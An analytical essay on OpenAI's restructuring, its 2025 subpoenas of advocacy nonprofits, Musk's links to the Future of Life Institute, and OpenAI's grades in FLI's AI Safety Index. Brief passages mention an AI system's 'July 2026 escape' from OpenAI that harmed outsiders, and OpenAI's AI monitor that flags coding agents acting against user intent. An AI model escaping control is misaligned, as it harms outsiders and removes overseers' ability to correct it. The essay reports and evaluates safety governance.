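The attorneys general restored much of the nonprofit's authority over safety. The corporation's directors must consider only the mission when they decide safety and security issues. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The committee also oversees safety during development, which matters for accidents like the July 2026 escape. Its chair must not sit on the corporation's board.

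The attorneys general also made the corporation adopt OpenAI's Charter, in which the company promises that if a safety-conscious project is close to building AGI before OpenAI does, it will stop competing with that project and start helping it. This is the closest OpenAI's rules come to a way out of the race to build AGI. But the promise is not in the corporation's founding certificate, where it would be legally binding.

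The critics lost on money and ownership. The profit caps are gone, and Microsoft's rights now extend to AGI. The Foundation will receive extra shares if the corporation's share value grows at least tenfold within 15 years. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* points out that OpenAI has not said how many. Not For Private Gain worries that the arrangement gives the Foundation a reason to favour speed over caution. The group still thinks the outcome goes against OpenAI's charitable mission, but calls it a "substantial improvement" on the December plan.

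The restructuring also bears on Tegmark's 2023 argument that a chief executive who paused alone would be replaced. The Foundation chooses OpenAI's directors, who are not allowed to put shareholders first on safety matters. They could therefore lawfully keep a chief executive who paused to make a model safer. But they might not do so under pressure from employees and investors, which led the board to reinstate Altman in 2023 after firing him.

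### The subpoenas

In October 2025 at least seven nonprofits disclosed that OpenAI had subpoenaed them, according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*. They included FLI, the San Francisco Foundation and Encode, a small group that campaigns for AI regulation. OpenAI issued the subpoenas in its legal fight with Musk, who was suing it over its move away from nonprofit control. In many of them, it asked whether Musk funded the nonprofit or was involved with it in any way.

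Encode's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, said a sheriff acting for OpenAI delivered a subpoena to his home. He said OpenAI wanted his communications with California lawmakers, students and former OpenAI employees about SB 53, a state law on AI transparency that Encode supported (The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*). Calvin accused OpenAI of using the Musk lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics.

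Ann O'Leary, one of the two lawyers who had signed OpenAI's letter to Bonta, said the company wanted "transparency in terms of who funded these organizations" and to know whether their backers owned stakes in its competitors (The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, and another prominent figure suggested that some AI safety groups were serving themselves or billionaires behind the scenes, according to Zeff (2025), in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*.

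Some of the demands had a plausible connection to the lawsuit. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments, according to a San Francisco Standard report quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15*, so OpenAI had grounds to ask whether the two were working together. It is much harder to see why OpenAI needed Calvin's messages about SB 53, since that law had nothing to do with who controlled the company. Such a demand can discourage criticism whatever its purpose, especially from a group as small as Encode, which had three people, according to Fortune's *A 3-person policy non-profit that worked on California's AI safety law* (2025).

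The tactic also drew criticism within OpenAI. Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, wrote on X in a personal capacity that "this doesn't seem great" and that he was possibly risking his career by saying so.

Musk's lawsuit went to trial in Oakland in April 2026. On 18 May an advisory jury found that he had sued after the three-year deadline, and the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed his claims. Neither ruled on whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission (Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026)). Musk said he would appeal, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Musk Loses Blockbuster OpenAI Suit as Jury Says Too Late* (2026). FLI has no known part in the case beyond the subpoena.

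### Musk's ties to FLI

OpenAI had more reason to ask FLI about Musk than to ask most of the other groups. In January 2015 he gave $10 million for AI research grants that FLI would run, according to CSER (2015), a research centre at Cambridge University that he also advised. He was still an adviser to FLI when he signed its pause letter in 2023. It is unclear when that role began or whether it has ended. FLI's biography of him, *Elon Musk*, lists no position at the institute, and FLI's *Our people* does not name him among its five directors.

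FLI does not appear to depend on Musk's money either. Future of Life Institute's *Finances* names the programmer Vitalik Buterin, who made a major gift in 2021, as FLI's largest donor "by far". FLI spent $46.2 million in 2025, more than four times Musk's 2015 gift, mostly from money it already had. It says that no donor influences its positions except Tallinn, who votes as one of its directors. It also refuses donations from AI companies, including Musk's SpaceXAI, but that rule would not necessarily stop Musk from giving his own money. FLI does not say when he last did.

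OpenAI has accused Musk of running a smear campaign through "intermediaries" (OpenAI), and in April 2026 Kwon asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to investigate Musk (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026)). The 2015 grant is poor evidence that FLI is part of such a campaign, because Musk made it eleven months before he helped found OpenAI and years before he fell out with the company.

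There is more reason for suspicion about the pause letter, because a pause would have given the AI company that Musk founded in 2023 time to catch up with OpenAI. That might explain why Musk signed, but it does not show that Tegmark wanted to help him. The ban on superintelligence that Tegmark now supports would apply to Musk's company as well as OpenAI.

Even a proven motive would not refute Tegmark's main arguments, because who funded FLI does not affect whether competition stops companies from pausing or whether people could control superintelligence. His ties to Musk matter more when he asks people to take his word for something, such as his account of what AI executives tell him in private. They are also a reason to look closely at how FLI produces its AI Safety Index, which grades OpenAI and its competitors on governance and other safety practices.

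## OpenAI's grades in the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute publishes the *AI Safety Index* about twice a year, using grades from outside experts. In the latest edition (2026), OpenAI received a C and ranked second of nine companies, behind Anthropic with a C+. Tegmark comments publicly on the results but is not one of the reviewers.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) launched the index in December 2024. Tegmark said its purpose was "to give the public a clear picture" of where the labs stood on safety, according to FLI's *AI Safety Index* (2024). FLI argues that competition may reward profits over safety, and that comparing companies publicly creates "reputational pressure" in the other direction. It hopes poor grades will embarrass companies into improving, so the index is also an attempt to slow the decline in safety standards without waiting for a law.

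### How FLI produces the grades

For the Summer 2026 edition, FLI chose 37 indicators, such as whether outsiders can test a model before its release, and sorted them into six domains. It gathered evidence on each company up to 3 June 2026, mostly from company documents, research papers and news reports. It also surveyed the nine companies, and five answered, including OpenAI, which had also answered the Winter 2025 survey. OpenAI answered before the reviewers graded it, so its answers explain its practices but do not respond to its grades.

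Seven unpaid reviewers then read the evidence. They gave each company one letter grade per domain, not per indicator, and decided for themselves which indicators mattered most. Not every reviewer graded every domain. FLI converted the letters into numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ down to 0 for an F, and averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain. The overall score is the average of the six domain scores.

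OpenAI's grades in the last three editions were:

| Domain | What it covers | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Tests for dangerous abilities | C | B | C+ |
| Current harms | Safety of existing products | B | C- | C |
| Safety frameworks | Written rules for handling dangerous models | C | C+ | C+ |
| Existential safety | Plans for controlling AI as capable as people or more so | F | D | D+ |
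| Governance | Legal structure and treatment of whistleblowers | C- | C+ | C |
| Information sharing | Openness and conduct in public policy | B | B | B- |
| **Overall** | | **C (2.10)** | **C+ (2.31)** | **C (2.28)** |

### What the fall to a C means

OpenAI received a D+ in the first edition of the index, according to the United Nations University. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) raised the grade to a C in its *FLI AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) and to a C+ in the Winter edition, *AI Safety Index* (2025). The early rise is only rough evidence that OpenAI improved, because FLI kept changing the assessment. The first edition had 42 indicators, according to Tom's Guide's *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard*, and the panel has since varied between six and eight people.

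OpenAI's latest fall, from a C+ to a C, means very little. Its score dropped by 0.03 from the Winter edition, less than 1% of the scale, which left it 0.02 below the 2.3 needed for a C+. Google DeepMind's score dropped by 0.07, but it kept its C because its earlier score was further above the minimum for that grade.

If all seven reviewers graded OpenAI in all six domains, raising one reviewer's grade in one domain by a single step, such as from C to C+, would have raised OpenAI's overall score by 0.3 / (7 × 6), or about 0.007. About three such steps would have restored the C+. Between the two editions, two reviewers left the panel, one joined and FLI added two indicators, so OpenAI's score could easily have moved this much without any change in its behaviour. FLI's full report lists 2.28 as a C+ in one passage but as a C in its tables.

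OpenAI's grades in individual domains changed more than its overall grade. Its grade for current harms fell from B to C- in 2025, after reports of ChatGPT users who became psychotic or killed themselves. The reviewers advised OpenAI to do more to prevent such cases and to "act less adversarially toward alleged victims" (Cumming, 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*).

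OpenAI's grade for risk assessment fell from B to C+ in 2026, but the company now leads that domain. The reviewers praised its strong external testing, and two thought it covered the widest range of risks. However, no company had run trials on its flagship model to measure how much it helps people cause harm, and OpenAI pays some of its outside testers, which limits their independence.

### The evidence behind the D+

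Existential safety remains OpenAI's worst domain, with a grade of D+, although no company scored higher there. On the reviewers' scale, a D means a "weak strategy" with vague or incomplete plans, and a C means a basic strategy.

FLI found no explicit strategy from OpenAI for keeping AGI under control. It also found no plan from OpenAI or any of the other eight companies that quantified the risk of failure. Stuart Russell, one of the reviewers, asked for proof that the yearly risk of losing control is below one in a hundred million, in line with requirements for nuclear reactors. He said AI executives admit that the risk could be one in ten or even one in three.

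OpenAI avoided an F because of its research and monitoring. It uses an AI model to monitor the reasoning and actions of its staff's coding agents and flag any that seem to be doing something the user did not intend. It also pledged $7.5 million to an alignment research fund that the UK AI Security Institute created. FLI counted 28 OpenAI publications on technical safety since 2023, compared with 46 from Anthropic and 40 from Google DeepMind.

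This is evidence of serious work on the problem, but the reviewers were right that it is not a plan. Even if a monitor catches an agent misbehaving today, that doesn't show how people would control a system much cleverer than the monitor. Several reviewers also thought OpenAI and Anthropic were "racing towards recursive self-improvement", which would make a plan more urgent.

A more immediate weakness was that OpenAI's outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use", according to its survey answers. The reviewers advised OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before it began. The escape that OpenAI disclosed in July, after FLI had stopped collecting evidence, showed that an unreleased system can harm outsiders. OpenAI deserves some credit for its candour, though, because no other company told FLI how its outside testing related to internal use. The others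 avoided the same criticism partly by saying less.

### Who can overrule the safety experts

OpenAI's C+ for safety frameworks is based mainly on its Preparedness Framework, the rules it applies to models that might cause severe harm. Staff test a model and report to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel that recommends what safeguards the model needs. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and the Safety and Security Committee can reverse leadership's decision.

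The reviewers' first recommendation was to end leadership's power to override the advisory group. The committee already provides a check, but it can act only after executives have decided. If the advisory group's decision were final, executives who wanted to release a model over its objections would have to persuade the committee first. The reviewers also wanted measurable danger thresholds that outsiders could enforce, and a promise to tell the authorities when a model crosses one. OpenAI's framework does not require it to notify anyone outside the company.

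The AI Safety Index criticised OpenAI, along with Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, for weakening earlier promises to pause. An early version of OpenAI's framework allowed it to deploy only models whose risk was "medium" or lower after safeguards. The current version says OpenAI will halt development of a model that reaches the highest danger level until it has specified adequate safeguards. But it also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protection.

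That exception makes OpenAI's caution depend on its least cautious competitor. If every company has such an exception, one reckless release could lead them all to loosen their rules. OpenAI made the change in its current framework, which dates from April 2025, before FLI published the second edition of the index. OpenAI's grade for safety frameworks then rose from C to C+ and stayed there, so the weaker promise does not explain why its overall grade fell.

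### Governance and openness

The governance grade covers OpenAI's corporate structure and its treatment of employees who raise concerns. In the Winter edition, reviewers considered OpenAI's new public benefit corporation structure better than that of an ordinary company, but noted that it had drawn criticism.

Of the nine companies, only OpenAI and Anthropic publish a whistleblowing policy. FLI gave OpenAI's policy an average score of 5.4 out of 10, close to Google's 5.6 and Anthropic's 5.7. OpenAI got full marks for explaining how staff can report concerns outside the company and for acknowledging reports within seven days. It got zero for anonymous reporting that lets investigators write back and for checking, after an investigation ends, whether anyone retaliates against the whistleblower.

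The reviewers thought OpenAI's record was worse than its policy. They pointed to an executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026 after she opposed a planned erotica feature in ChatGPT. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination. It is reasonable to ask whether OpenAI retaliated against her, but the order of events is not enough to tell.

OpenAI earned its B- for information sharing partly by publishing detailed rules for how its models should behave and regular reports on how it stops criminals and foreign governments from misusing them. It does not publish the standing instructions, or system prompts, that it gives its deployed models.

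The reviewers also told OpenAI to align its public-policy positions with its safety commitments. Brockman co-founded Leading the Future, a political fund that has raised more than $125 million and opposes AI regulation it considers burdensome. OpenAI says it does not directly fund any such group, and it has endorsed an Illinois AI safety bill, SB 315.

The reviewers faulted OpenAI for opposing California's SB 53, but the evidence sheet FLI supplied lists "no public stance" on the bill. The sheet does mention a letter in which OpenAI urged California to align with federal and global rules instead of adding its own. The reviewers may reasonably have read that as opposition, but FLI should have explained the discrepancy.

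### Tegmark's reading

Tegmark told Fortune in December 2025 that the reviewers found it "kind of jarring" that companies were pursuing superintelligence without a plan for managing it safely. The grades support him, since no company has scored above a D+ for existential safety in either of the last two editions. The reviewers make the same complaint in their written comments.

Tegmark's main comment on the 2026 results was that "AI companies are sprinting toward a cliff", which Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) quoted from FLI's press release. He added that the companies kept racing to build superintelligence despite acknowledging its great risks. The index can show that OpenAI is building more capable systems without an adequate published plan, but not whether this will end in disaster or how soon. For that, Tegmark relies on his separate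 argument that people could not control superintelligence. Someone who thought superintelligence was impossible could therefore agree with every grade and still reject his warning.

Tegmark also said in December 2025 that American AI companies "remain less regulated than restaurants" and that they kept lobbying against binding safety standards. The index grades lobbying, and OpenAI's record partly supports his claim about it. In 2023, Altman asked the Senate to license powerful models, but two years later he told Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. OpenAI's support for the Illinois bill came after Tegmark's statement.

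The restaurant comparison is about the law, which the index does not grade. It is fair as a complaint that companies do not need safety approval before they release a model. But it had become less accurate by July 2026, when Tegmark repeated it with sandwiches. The month before, the US Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to suspend a newly released model, citing national security, and similar restrictions later applied to an OpenAI model. The government could evidently stop a release, although it used export controls and not a safety law.

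### Is FLI a fair judge?

FLI chooses what the index measures, and it campaigns against the development of superintelligence, which OpenAI is trying to build. Two of the ten information-sharing indicators directly reward cooperation with FLI. One is whether a company answered FLI's survey, and the other is whether it endorsed FLI's Superintelligence Statement.

If the reviewers weighted all ten indicators equally, each would make up 1/60 of the overall score, and full marks instead of zero on one would add 4.3/60, or about 0.07. Endorsing the statement could therefore have raised OpenAI's score from 2.28 to 2.35, enough for a C+, though answering the survey would already have earned it the same amount.

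These two indicators seem to have had little effect on the grades. Z.ai, a Chinese company, got a D for information sharing even though its chief executive signed the statement and the company answered the survey. Anthropic, whose leaders did not sign, got a B+.

The choice of reviewers is a more serious problem. FLI says it picked them partly for their "absence of conflicts of interest", but one of them, Sneha Revanur, is the founder and president of Encode, which OpenAI subpoenaed in 2025. Russell had signed the open letter against OpenAI's restructuring, and corporate structure is part of the governance grade. Neither fact shows that they graded unfairly, and people who know enough to judge AI companies often have opinions about them. But nobody from an organisation in a legal dispute with a company should grade that company, at least without a clear disclosure beside the grades.

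One hostile reviewer could plausibly have kept OpenAI from getting a C+, but probably didn't change its rank. If all seven reviewers graded every domain and one marked OpenAI a full letter too low throughout, fair marking would raise its score by 1/7, or about 0.14, to 2.42. That would be a C+, still behind Anthropic's 2.66 and ahead of Google DeepMind's 2.01.

OpenAI came second and Musk's xAI got an F, so the results do not look like a campaign against OpenAI or a favour to Musk. FLI also publishes the evidence it gave the reviewers and the companies' survey answers, so anyone, including OpenAI, can look for errors.

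FLI acknowledges gaps in this evidence, which comes mostly from what companies choose to disclose. FLI cannot verify what they say about themselves and often cannot tell poor safety from poor transparency. The index is therefore a better guide to whether OpenAI has given the public reason to trust it than to how safe its systems are.

FLI keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, which may help reviewers be frank but prevents outsiders from checking whether Revanur's grades for OpenAI differed from the other reviewers'. FLI could publish the grades without names, or show what each company's score would be with any one reviewer left out.
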